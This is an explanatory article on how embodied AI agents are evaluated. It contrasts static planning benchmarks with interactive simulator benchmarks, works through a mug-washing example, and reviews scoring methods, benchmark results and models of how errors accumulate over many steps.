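# Testing language and vision-language agents in interactive embodied environments, and why static planning benchmarks can overstate ability

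## Embodied agents and the parts of a benchmark

An embodied agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it through a body. The body may be physical, such as a robot arm, or simulated, such as a camera and a hand that move through a rendered kitchen. In the past few years, researchers have built such agents around large language models. The early agents handled only text. Later ones use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text that can name an action, such as "pick up the mug".

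Benchmarks for embodied agents are broadly either static or interactive. A static benchmark (sometimes called "offline") asks for a plan or an answer and scores it, and nothing the model writes changes what it sees next. An interactive benchmark lets the agent act, updates the environment, and shows the agent the result before its next action. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't test what happens when the environment, such as a kitchen, differs from what the plan assumed. A model can therefore score well on them and still make a poor agent. The gap between static scores and performance as an agent depends a good deal on what the model does inside the agent and how the benchmark works.

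Putting a washed mug in the cupboard is easy to describe. The difficulty is in the preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action can succeed. The agent's hand must be empty before it can grasp the mug, and the mug must be in the sink before the agent can wash it with a sponge. People seldom write these conditions down. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 language models on household decisions and found that they often miss what ordinary language leaves out. For example, "put the turkey on the table" means putting the turkey on a plate and the plate on the table.

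### What the language model does

The most limited job for the model is naming skills. The agent already has a repertoire, such as "find an apple" or "turn on the faucet", and the model only decides which skill comes next. The baseline planner in *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) picks the skill that the language model rates most probable, given the instruction and the skills chosen so far. Such a planner uses no images, so it can write out the whole mug task without seeing the mug. If nothing tells it that a step has failed, it runs in open loop, meaning that it follows its plan regardless of results.

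A model that receives a new image before every choice works in closed loop, deciding one step at a time. In *EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu et al., 2025), the model sees all earlier images and actions and picks one option from a list of movements, object interactions and answers. In *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden et al., 2026), the agent writes out the whole remaining plan at every turn, but only the first action runs. On the next turn, it receives the old plan and a new image so that it can check the plan against the image. Neither benchmark tests motor control, since an action such as "pick up the mug" succeeds whenever its preconditions hold.

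A direct controller has no skills to call, so it must decide where the gripper goes. For this, robotics researchers have mostly used vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn from robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried general-purpose models without any robot training. The model receives three camera views and the measured position of both arms, and outputs a target position, orientation and gripper opening. Ordinary planning software converts the target into joint movements. The team deliberately provided no "pick" or "place" function, because it would solve part of the task outside the model.

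These roles overlap. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a model can act through a body by calling skills, controlling the body directly, or writing a program that carries out several actions before the model decides again, and one system may use all three within a single task. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) distinguishes five interfaces by what the model outputs and how that output reaches the motors. The finer classification is probably better for engineering, but the important thing when interpreting scores is how much of the task has already been done for the model.

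### The parts

An interactive benchmark has the same eight parts whatever the model's role. They determine how an episode, meaning one attempt at one task, begins, runs and ends.

| Part | What it settles | In the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Where everything is at the start, and in what condition | Dirty mug on the counter, empty sink, closed cupboard, empty hand |
| Instruction | The goal in words | "Put a washed mug in the cupboard" |
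| Observations | What the agent receives before each action | A camera image, perhaps a note that the last action failed |
| Action set | The moves open to the agent | Pick up, put, open, close, turn on, turn off, clean |
| Environment dynamics | How each action changes the state, and when it fails | Food in the sink blocks the tap |
| Stopping rule | When the episode ends | The goal holds, or the agent has used up its actions |
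| Goal checker | The program that reads the state and decides on success | Is the mug clean? Is it in a cupboard? |
| Metric | How many episodes become one number | The share of episodes that succeed |

A static benchmark keeps the instruction and the metric, usually describes the initial state, and replaces most of the other parts with a marking scheme.

The dynamics usually come from a simulator. Several household benchmarks use AI2-THOR, a collection of simulated rooms from the research institute Ai2. It records the state of each object, such as whether a mug is clean or dirty, and empty or full of coffee. According to Ai2's *object state changes*, a page of the simulator's manual, an action on an object fails if the object is too far away or out of the camera's frame, unless the experimenter overrides the rule. Ai2's *interactive physics* adds that picking something up also fails if there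 is an obstruction at the hand. Some changes, such as cooking an egg or breaking a vase, are permanent until the scene resets. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household instructions, gives the example of an agent that has to clean an apple and put it in the fridge but slices the only apple in the kitchen, after which it can no longer complete the task.

Stopping rules determine how much trial and error an agent is allowed. Cheng and colleagues allow 24 steps per task. Tupini and colleagues scale the step limit to the length of a known solution and also end the episode after ten impossible actions in a row. Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, where one widely used setup allows 500 control steps, or about 20 seconds of motion at 25 steps a second.

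The goal checker evaluates goal predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state, such as "the mug is in the cupboard". In one AsgardBench task, the agent must drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and store it. The checker requires the coffee to be drunk and the mug to be clean and in a cabinet. It also requires the tap and stove to be off and the fridge to be shut, so an agent that does everything asked but leaves the water running fails.

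The usual metric is the success rate, the share of episodes that the checker counts as successful. It means little without the other seven parts. GPT-4 completed 40% of the household tasks in its LoTa-Bench run, where it only had to name skills. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model that OpenAI released in 2026, completed 22% of its RoboDojo episodes as a direct controller. This difference does not show that GPT-4 is better at controlling robots. The success rate also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model its images and turns its replies into motion. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-6 Astra fixed and changed only the harness, mainly by letting the model keep its full history, stopping each motion early, adding estimated depth and allowing the model to compute coordinates in code. The model's RoboDojo score, which gives partial credit, rose from 29.7 to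 50.3 out of 100.

### The decision process

Most of these parts have a place in one standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, use for agents with cameras, the agent's problem comes down to this:

choose π to maximise Pr(s_end ⊨ L), where aₜ ~ π(a | L, hₜ)

- L is the instruction.
- aₜ is the action at step t, which the agent takes from the action set.
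- hₜ is the history: every image the agent has received and every action it has taken up to step t.
- π is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given L and hₜ. Here it is the language model together with its harness.
- s_end is the true state of the environment when the episode ends, either because the task has succeeded or because the steps have run out.
- The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Pr is probability. The goal checker returns 1 if s_end satisfies L and 0 if it does not, so maximising this probability is the same as maximising the expected result of the check.

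The formula also relies on two functions. The transition function T describes the environment dynamics by giving the next state from the current state and the action. "Markov" means that T does not depend on any earlier states or actions. The observation function O gives the image that the agent receives in a given state.

Partial observability matters most here. The state includes the inside of every closed cupboard, while the agent has only its images. In Shridhar and colleagues' benchmark, a planner with perfect knowledge of each scene produced the example solutions, but the agents under test had only a first-person camera. Because the agent sees only part of the state, its policy depends on the whole history. For example, a mug that has left the frame is still dirty, but the latest image will not show it.

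In these terms, a static test gives the model L and, at most, a description or picture of the starting state. The model must write out all the actions without seeing the later images in hₜ. If the starting description is complete and the dynamics are predictable, a plan that is good on paper will also work in the environment. Otherwise, the model is planning for a state it has partly guessed.

### The mug, step by step

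Here is a plan for the mug task, with the facts each action needs. Most of these preconditions follow the world rules Tupini and colleagues give their agents, with "cabinet" changed to "cupboard". Every action also requires its object to be in view.

1. Pick up the mug. The hand must be empty.
2. Put the mug in the sink. The mug must be in the hand, and the sink must have room.
3. Pick up the sponge. The hand must be empty again.
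4. Turn on the tap. The sink must hold nothing except dishes or cookware.
5. Clean the mug. The mug must be in the sink, the sponge in the hand and the water running.
6. Turn off the tap. The tap must be on.
7. Put the sponge on the counter. The sponge must be in the hand.
8. Open the cupboard. It must be closed.
9. Pick up the mug. The hand must be empty, which is the reason for step 7.
10. Put the mug in the cupboard. The mug must be in the hand and the cupboard open.
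11. Close the cupboard. It must be open.

The number of steps depends on the action set. In AsgardBench the same job takes nineteen actions, because the agent needs a separate "find" action whenever it moves on to something out of view. In ALFRED the agent also walks and turns in small increments, and the example solutions average fifty steps. A direct controller could take hundreds of control steps before the mug was in the sink.

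The initial state can change while the instruction stays the same. Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement opens with two such cases, a mug that is already clean and a sink full of other things, and they cause quite different problems.

If the mug is already clean, steps 8 to 11 are enough. An agent that follows all eleven steps still succeeds, since washing a clean mug does no harm. It wastes seven actions, which matters only under a tight budget. But if the goal says the mug must be "washed", the four-step version passes a checker that looks only at the final state and fails one that requires a washing action. Both kinds of checker exist. Li and colleagues note that one of their two simulators defines success by the final state and the other puts conditions on the order of actions, and they write goals in a logical notation that can express either. Tupini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity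 for dishes by requiring a clean mug only "if it starts dirty".

A sink with a potato already in it is a worse problem. Steps 1 to 3 succeed if there is room for the mug, but then the tap will not turn on. A closed-loop agent may notice the potato, put down the sponge, move the potato to the counter and pick up the sponge again, which takes four extra actions. A fixed script continues with the plan, which had no errors on paper. The cleaning fails, and the script then puts the sponge on the counter, opens the cupboard, picks up the mug and, if the simulator allows dirty mugs in cupboards, shuts it inside.

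### A short history

ALFRED, which Shridhar and colleagues released in December 2019 and presented in 2020, paired about 25,000 human-written instructions with 8,055 example solutions in 120 simulated rooms, some of them used only for testing. Their baseline, a network trained on those solutions, succeeded less than 5% of the time. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models such as GPT-3, without special training, to plan everyday tasks such as making breakfast. The plans sounded sensible, but only 18% could run in a household simulator. Translating each step into the nearest action the simulator allowed raised that to 79%, though human judges found the translated plans somewhat less correct. In 2024, Choi and colleagues replaced the human judges with an automatic check of the simulator's final state. Two benchmarks in 2025 tested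 vision-language models. Yang and colleagues assembled 1,128 tasks in four environments, ranging from household chores to moving a robot arm. Cheng and colleagues built 328 tasks on which untrained people succeeded 97% of the time and the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded 25% of the time.

Frontier models can now also control robots directly. GPT-4 had already generated arm movements without any robot training, as Zhang and colleagues recount, though it relied on separate models to detect the objects. In 2026 the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, tested over 2,100 simulated episodes on the public benchmark RoboDojo, ranked above all 40 publicly listed robot policies, all of which had learned from robot data. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer than 1% of episodes with the same action interface. Zhang and colleagues found Astra strongest on tasks that depended on understanding the instruction,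 such as arranging digits into the largest number, and weak on tasks that depended on touch. It never managed to insert a set of tubes into a rack, a task on which the best of the trained policies succeeded 59% of the time.

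## How static benchmarks score a plan

Static benchmarks turn a model's text into a score in four main ways. They measure its similarity to a reference plan, have a person or another model judge it, replace the plan with questions that have known answers, or check the plan formally against the rules of the environment. A plan can do well under one method and fail under another, which is easiest to see with a plan that has a single flaw. Take the eleven steps for the mug task and leave out step 7, in which the agent puts the sponge on the counter:

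*Pick up the mug, put the mug in the sink, pick up the sponge, turn on the tap, clean the mug, turn off the tap, open the cupboard, pick up the mug, put the mug in the cupboard, close the cupboard.*

Most readers would approve this plan, but a one-handed agent cannot carry it out because it is still holding the sponge when it reaches for the mug the second time.

### Similarity to a reference plan

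This method needs a human-written plan for each task and a measure of overlap. Huang and colleagues used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that appear in both plans in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other:

similarity = LCS(plan, reference) / length of the longer plan

The flawed mug plan contains ten of the eleven reference steps in the right order, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91. Another plan works, but it opens the cupboard first, turns on the tap before picking up the sponge, and puts the sponge down before turning off the tap. Only eight of its eleven steps match the reference order, so it scores 0.73.

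Huang and colleagues compared human-written plans for the same task and found a highest similarity of 0.489. A good plan from a model can therefore easily score below 0.5, and most of their tasks had only one human plan to compare against.

*Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) also objects that LCS ignores where in the plan the shared steps fall and, because it compares only words, cannot show whether the plan picks the right one of two objects with the same name. The paper instead runs the plan in a simulator as far as it will go and measures how much the resulting scene overlaps with a reference scene. This removes the penalty for a different order but loses the main advantage of LCS, which is that it needs no simulator.

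### Human and model judges

A judge can accept a good plan that nobody wrote down in advance. Huang and colleagues had ten people judge, yes or no, whether the listed steps would complete each task. The judges approved 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model but only 70% of the plans written by other people, partly because those people had to use a restricted vocabulary of actions. Only about 8% of the same GPT-3 plans could run in the simulator. A smaller GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on human plans scored higher on similarity than the large model (34% against 18%), but the judges approved fewer of its plans (65%).

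Human judges tend to fill in missing steps without noticing. Huang and colleagues suspected this when their annotators approved short plans that skipped obvious actions. Judges would probably also approve the flawed mug plan, which leaves out putting down the sponge, because hardly anyone thinks of that as a step.

Language models now often score the plans. In *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 699 questions for vision-language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares each answer with the correct one. Where several answers are valid, it also receives a hint that lists acceptable variations, such as steps that can be done in either order. This fixes the worst fault of LCS, as long as the person writing the hint thought of the variation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human markers on all 200 answers that the team checked. Its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or about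 ten of the 699 questions, which is small compared with the differences between most of the models.

The judge compares the text of the plan with the reference and never runs the plan. It would probably fail the flawed mug plan, because the plan lacks a step that the reference contains. If the hint treated the sponge as a detail, the plan would pass.

### Questions about images

Scoring is simplest when the model answers questions instead of writing a plan. It receives one or more images and a question, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, gives the example of EgoPlan-Bench, which has about 3,400 question-and-answer pairs on the next action in a first-person video.

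In *Static and Plugged*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built StaticEmbodiedBench around keyframes, the few moments on which a task depends, such as identifying the right object or grasping it in the right place. They argue that the path between these moments varies and rarely matters. They started with over 300,000 frames from existing datasets and used a GPT-based classifier to cut these to about 4,000. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers for the remaining frames, and human reviewers corrected or discarded the results until 1,000 remained.

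The questions test macro planning, micro perception and stage-wise reasoning. For macro planning, the model sees the first frame of a task and has to break the instruction into steps. For micro perception, it also sees the first frame, but has to recognise details of the scene. For stage-wise reasoning, it sees a frame from roughly 50% to 75% of the way through the task and has to work out which step the robot has reached and what should come next. The best of 19 models, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, scored 89% on macro planning and 53% on stage-wise reasoning. Every other model also did worse in the middle of a task than at the start. Even this static test suggests that writing a plan and tracking progress through it are different abilities.

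This benchmark can only sample the model's beliefs at particular moments, so it never scores the flawed mug plan itself. If the frame shows water running over a clean mug, the right answer is "turn off the tap", which is also the next step in the flawed plan. If the tap is off and the gripper still holds the sponge, the right answer is "put down the sponge". A model following the flawed plan would answer "open the cupboard" and be marked wrong, although opening the cupboard at that point is allowed and harmless. The mistake comes one step later, when the agent reaches for the mug with the cupboard open and the sponge still in its gripper. A recording of someone doing the task correctly has no frame that shows this.

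Feng and colleagues use 183 multiple-choice and 516 open-ended questions on spatial cognition, temporal reasoning and multi-step planning. Because most are open-ended, random guessing would score only 6.5%. In the planning questions, a model might have to order actions under constraints, load containers of limited capacity, or list the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest of the 28 models tested, at 75.0%, ahead of Kimi K3 at 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.8%. The team did not test GPT-6 Astra.

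Some large differences don't show in the totals. On the rearrangement questions, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58% and Kimi K3 scored 10%. For the ten models that could answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning raised planning scores by an average of 31 points, about twice the gain in spatial cognition. Irrelevant images greatly lowered small models' scores. For example, Qwen3.5-2B answered 93% of one set of spatial questions correctly from a single useful view, but only 23% after the team added four misleading views.

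### Formal validation

A validator is a program that steps through the plan on paper. It needs a formal description of the environment, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the objects, the facts that can hold and the actions. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, del(*a*). Starting from the initial set of facts s₀, a plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid for the goal G if:

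- pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every step i, so that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes;
- sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), which gives the new set of facts after each action;
- G ⊆ sₙ, so that the goal holds at the end.

For the flawed plan, the only fact that causes trouble is what the hand holds.

| Step | Hand before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the mug | Empty | Valid |
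| 2. Put the mug in the sink | Mug | Valid |
| 3. Pick up the sponge | Empty | Valid |
| 4. Turn on the tap | Sponge | Valid |
| 5. Clean the mug | Sponge | Valid |
| 6. Turn off the tap | Sponge | Valid |
| 7. Open the cupboard | Sponge | Valid |
| 8. Pick up the mug | Sponge | Fails: the hand must be empty |

The validator stops there, with a clean mug in the sink. A good validator also reports why it stopped. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated world of stackable blocks. Its plan checker identifies the first illegal action and explains in plain language which rule it breaks, so that the agent can correct the plan before acting.

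A validator must check both that every action can run and that the plan achieves its goal. Huang and colleagues point out that a program that makes the agent wander around the house is executable but achieves nothing.

Frontier models now do well on this kind of test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new PDDL tasks, some with hundreds of blocks to stack, and checked every plan with the validator VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Older findings that language models cannot write valid plans are out of date, at least where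 someone has written out the whole environment.

Formal validation is only as accurate as the validator's description of the environment. If the rule for "turn on the tap" does not mention food in the sink, the validator will approve a plan that fails when there is a potato in the sink. Free-text plans add another risk because they have to be translated first, and the translation can be wrong. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used language models to turn plans into input for NuSMV, a program that checks whether a formal model satisfies given properties. The method judged validity correctly 96% of the time with GPT-5 and about 52% of the time with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the intent of the original plan, so the checker approved something slightly different from what the agent would do.

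### Testing the parts of planning separately

A validator shows which step fails, but not whether the model misinterpreted the goal, left out a step or used incorrect rules. The Embodied Agent Interface (Li et al., 2024) separates these causes by testing four parts of planning one at a time and supplying the rest from correct data or existing tools. The models receive a written description of the objects and their relations, with no images.

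| Part | What the model writes | How the benchmark marks it | A model with the flawed mug plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The instruction as a list of formal facts | Overlap with the correct list | Passes: the mug is clean and in the cupboard |
| Subgoal decomposition | A sequence of states to reach | A search program finds actions that reach each state, and the benchmark runs them | Probably passes, since the search can put the sponge down |
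| Action sequencing | The full list of actions | The benchmark runs them and checks the goal | Fails at step 8 |
| Transition modelling | The preconditions and effects of each action | Overlap with human-written rules, and whether a planning program can find a plan with them | Depends on whether its rule for "pick up" includes an empty hand |

Missing steps were the most common problem in action sequencing. On the 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, one of the two household simulators, 47% of GPT-4o's plans could not run, including 36% that failed because of a missing step like the one in the mug plan. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, had missing steps in 6% of its plans and reached the goal in 81%. In goal interpretation, the typical error was to mistake an intermediate step for the goal. For the task "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer among the facts that should hold at the end.

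In transition modelling, a planner's success with a model's rules is poor evidence that the rules are correct. On VirtualHome, the other simulator, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules scored only 34 out of 100 for overlap with the human-written ones, yet a planning program using Gemini's rules found a plan 92% of the time, the highest rate of all 18 models. Models often left object states out of the preconditions, and an action with fewer preconditions is easier to plan with. Li and colleagues warn that the resulting plans may not work in the actual environment.

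Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, go further in isolating planning. Their environment is a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt gives every object's coordinates and every rule, so a failure should not come from poor vision, a vague instruction or unknown physics. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Predict:** given a list of actions, the model works out where the agent ends up.
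- **Plan:** given a target object, the model writes the actions that reach it.
- **Decompose:** given a mission, the model writes a list of subgoals, and a solver called OmniBot carries them out.

Predicting where a sequence of actions would end was much easier than planning a route. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right final position for 77% of sequences of 26 or more actions. It found a valid route for 48% of the tasks that needed 21 to 30 actions and for 22% of those that needed more. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different layouts, but the difference is large. The Claude models' written reasoning suggests why planning was harder. They propose an L-shaped route, check it for obstacles, shift it by a row or column if necessary, and commit to the first clear route. This method gives nearly shortest routes when it works, but it fails when the route needs more than a simple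 bend.

In the Decompose task, the solver can fill in subgoals that the model left out, such as opening a door on the way. It never receives the final goal, so it cannot add the essential steps of the mission itself. Malek and colleagues report three scores. The comprehension rate is the share of missions that succeed with any amount of help from the solver, and the precision rate is the share that succeed with none. The third score measures how much of the solver's work the model saved:

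assistance score = max(0, (M − N) / M) if the mission succeeds, and 0 if it does not

M is the number of subgoals the solver needs when it works alone, and N is the number it has to add to the model's list. If each of the eleven mug steps counted as a subgoal, the flawed plan would pass on comprehension, fail on precision and have an assistance score of 10/11, or 0.91.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a comprehension rate of 89% and a precision rate of 60%. For missions of ten or more subgoals, all seven models had a precision rate of zero, while their comprehension rates stayed between 53% and 72%. The zero overstates the problem a little, because the models must also reproduce some of the solver's conventions, such as a final "drop" after picking something up. But most omissions were real. GPT-5.4, for example, included the red door that its instruction mentioned but left out the other doors on the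 route.

### The case for static tests

The most obvious argument for static tests is that they need less data, time and hardware. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a static test needs under a megabyte of data per task, minutes to set up and about 0.1 seconds per question. Simulation needs 1 to 5 gigabytes, hours or days of setup and about 10 seconds per task, on hardware that costs $100 to $1,000. A real robot costs more than $10,000 and takes days or weeks to set up. Their estimate of zero hardware cost for static testing leaves out the computing needed to run the model.

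Static tests are repeatable because every model gets the same input, whereas in an interactive test two models are in different situations as soon as they choose different actions.

The best argument for static benchmarks is that they make failures easier to diagnose. Malek and colleagues note that if an agent in a household simulator fails to fetch a key, the cause could be its perception, an ambiguous instruction, a fact lost in a long prompt, a misunderstanding of the rules or poor planning, and a single success rate does not distinguish among these. A model can also choose the right action and still fail because the robot's grip slips, so Feng and colleagues test the choice of action without having a robot carry it out.

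Xiao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that static scores predict how well a system will act, but their evidence is thin. They ran 50 tasks on a real robot arm with Octo, a vision-language-action model, and compared its real success on each task with its static score, which measures how close its predicted movements come to a human expert's. The average correlation was 0.66, so the static score accounts for a little under half of the variation. Because they tested only one model, this shows that the static score partly predicts which tasks will be hard for Octo, but not that the benchmark ranks different models correctly. For high-level planning, they say that the gap between static and real performance "can often be negligible" because the choices are discrete, but they did not measure that gap.

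### Hidden objects, failed actions and the agent's own mistakes

Most of these benchmarks give the model everything it needs to know. The Embodied Agent Interface lists the objects and their relations, LLM-BabyBench gives coordinates, and a PDDL task states every relevant fact. In a real kitchen, the mug might be in a closed dishwasher, and the agent would have to open doors to find it. An image question can show a closed door, but the model has no way to open it. Scores can drop sharply when a model lacks full information and can't start over. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 simulated robot tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and restart at will, but 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most cases, no restarts.

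Static tests also assume that actions work. In a formal description, an action always has its stated effect if its preconditions hold, so a mug never slips and a cupboard door never sticks. Static scores therefore can't show whether a model would notice a failed action, or whether it would try again or carry on as if the action had worked. Jobs and colleagues, citing the survey by Li, Chen and colleagues, say that benchmarks rarely test whether agents can adapt a plan after an early error.

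Third, static benchmarks leave out the effects of the model's own mistakes. A wrong answer doesn't change the next question, whereas a wrong step in a kitchen changes the situation for every later step. If a model chooses the right next action 95% of the time, and errors are independent and cannot be undone, it would score 95% on single-step questions but complete all eleven steps of the mug task only about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹).

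Static scoring can also understate ability. A formal validator fails the flawed mug plan outright, but an agent that received the message "your hand is not empty" at step 8 could put the sponge down and continue, adding two actions: the failed grasp and the forgotten step.

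## How interactive benchmarks run an episode

In an interactive benchmark, the agent and the environment take turns. EmbodiedBench, the collection of 1,128 tasks from Yang and colleagues, runs each episode as a loop:

1. The simulator loads the scene and returns a first image.
2. The harness gives the model the instruction, the permitted actions, some worked examples, the latest image, and a text record of the agent's earlier actions and their results.
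3. The model describes the image, comments on what has gone wrong so far, reasons about the goal, and writes a plan of one or more actions.
4. The simulator tries the next action in the plan. The state changes if the action's preconditions hold and stays the same if they do not.
5. The simulator returns a new image and a short message, which for a failed action may include the reason.
6. The goal checker reads the state. The episode ends in success if the goal holds and in failure if the agent has run out of steps.
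7. If the action failed or the plan is finished, the model makes a new plan, starting again from step 2. Otherwise the simulator tries the next action, as in step 4.

In this loop, the model can recover from the flawed mug plan, which omits putting down the sponge. When the eighth action fails, the model discards the rest of the plan and writes a new one that starts by putting down the sponge. The episode succeeds after twelve actions, as long as the simulator's message is clear, the model acts on it, and the step limit is at least twelve.

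The loop is only partly closed, because Yang and colleagues let the model plan several actions at once to reduce the number of model calls. This helps most when a single small movement barely changes the image. The model gets no new image until the plan runs out or an action fails. If an action is valid but has the wrong result, such as putting the mug on the wrong shelf, the rest of the plan still runs.

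### EmbodiedBench and its scores

The four environments differ mainly in how much the model has to specify. In the household tasks of EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, it only names skills. In EB-ALFRED, "find an apple" takes the agent to the apple wherever it is. In EB-Habitat, the agent can go only to furniture and other places that hold things, so it may have to visit several before it finds the apple. In EB-Navigation, the model chooses from eight small movements, such as stepping forward or tilting the camera, and the agent succeeds by getting close enough to a named object.

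In EB-Manipulation, the model controls a robot arm by writing seven numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation, and whether it is open. Each position coordinate has 100 possible values and each angle has 120. This is hard for a general-purpose model, so the harness also draws numbered boxes around the objects and supplies their estimated positions. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on the basic tasks fell from 40% to 27%.

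Each environment also divides its tasks into subsets that each add one kind of difficulty. An instruction may describe a fridge by its purpose without naming it, surround the request with irrelevant text, or identify an object by its position or colour. Another subset contains long tasks, which in EB-ALFRED usually take more than 15 steps.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same four environments, with and without a large set of added tools (*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*). The table compares the best scores without those tools.

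| Environment | Tasks | Step limit | Best score, February 2025 | Best score without added tools, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 30 | 64% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82% (Claude 3.7) |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 30 | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 67% (Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.6) |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 20 | 58% (GPT-4o) | 62% (Claude 4.6) |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 15 | 29% (GPT-4o) | 38% (Claude 3.7) |

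The table probably understates the progress, because the same model scored lower in later runs. GPT-4o scored 56% on EB-ALFRED in Yang and colleagues' paper, 52% in *RoboGPT-R1* (2025), which trained a small model for the same tasks, and 48% in Zhou and colleagues' run. Its scores on EB-Habitat and EB-Navigation fell by 11 or 12 points between the first paper and the last. Comparisons within one team's results are safer. In Zhou and colleagues' tool-free runs on EB-ALFRED, GPT-5 scored 62%, 14 points above GPT-4o, and Claude 4.6 scored 81%. Stronger models have come out since, but studies of GPT-6 Astra have mostly used robot-control and navigation benchmarks.

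### Two variants of the loop

LoTa-Bench (Choi et al., 2024) leaves out most of the feedback. Its baseline planner keeps adding skills until it chooses "done" or reaches a maximum length, and the checker runs only once, at the end. The prompt lists the skills chosen so far but not their results. The benchmark also assumes the agent knows where every object is, and "put down" places an object on the surface the agent last visited.

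GPT-3 succeeded on 21% of the ALFRED tasks and GPT-4 on 40%, but GPT-4 was tested with a modified set-up because OpenAI offered it only through a chat interface that did not support the original method. On the benchmark's second dataset, which is scored by subgoals, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 (34% against 41%). Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's 162 failures on ALFRED by cause. About 60% came from choosing the wrong action or object, and another 13% from a lack of visual grounding, such as reaching for something inside a closed drawer.

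EB-ALFRED uses an improved version of LoTa-Bench's simulator code. Yang and colleagues added support for several objects of the same type, corrected errors in the simulator and rewrote unclear instructions. LoTa-Bench also left out one of ALFRED's seven task types, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable even though both use ALFRED tasks.

EmbodiedEval, from Cheng and colleagues, is closer to a fully closed loop, since the model chooses one action at a time and is told whether each action worked. The checker runs after every step. The benchmark simplifies movement by having the agent choose only a direction and move between fixed points in each scene. On tasks that end with a question, the agent can explore until it runs out of steps, but its first answer is final, and a wrong one ends the episode.

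Expert solutions take 10.7 steps on average, so the 24-step limit allows some unnecessary steps. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 25% overall, answering 36% of the questions about objects' attributes correctly but completing only 10% of the tasks that required changing something in the room. An agent that picked options at random scored 12% on the questions and 0% on the tasks.

### How errors accumulate

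The 57% estimate for the eleven-step mug task came from the simplest model of an episode, in which each of *T* independent steps succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the task:

P(success) = p^T

With p = 0.95 and T = 20, the figure drops to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A closed-loop agent can try again. Suppose it may retry each step once, and that a share *r* of failures can be repaired. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt or after a repairable failure and a successful retry:

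q = p + (1 − p) · r · p

If one failure in five can't be repaired, r = 0.8 and q = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. The agent's chance of completing all 20 steps is then 0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79, more than twice the 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 it would have without retries, even though its success rate on each attempt is the same.

But retries use up steps. The same model gives the success rate under different limits on the total number of actions:

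| Step limit | Retries possible | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% |
| 21 | 1 | 65% |
| 22 | 2 | 75% |
| No limit | One for each step | 79% |

Allowing unlimited retries at every step would raise the success rate only to 81%, because each step would still have a 1% chance of an irreversible failure. Extra steps help an agent that can recover from mistakes until most of its remaining failures are irreversible.

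The formula's weak point is its assumption that steps are independent, which can make its estimate too low or too high. If per-step success is 100% on half of the tasks and 90% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but average success over 20 steps is 56%, which is higher than the formula predicts because all the failures fall on the hard tasks. On the other hand, a mistake often makes the next step harder, as when a knocked-over cup blocks the gripper, and the formula then overestimates success.

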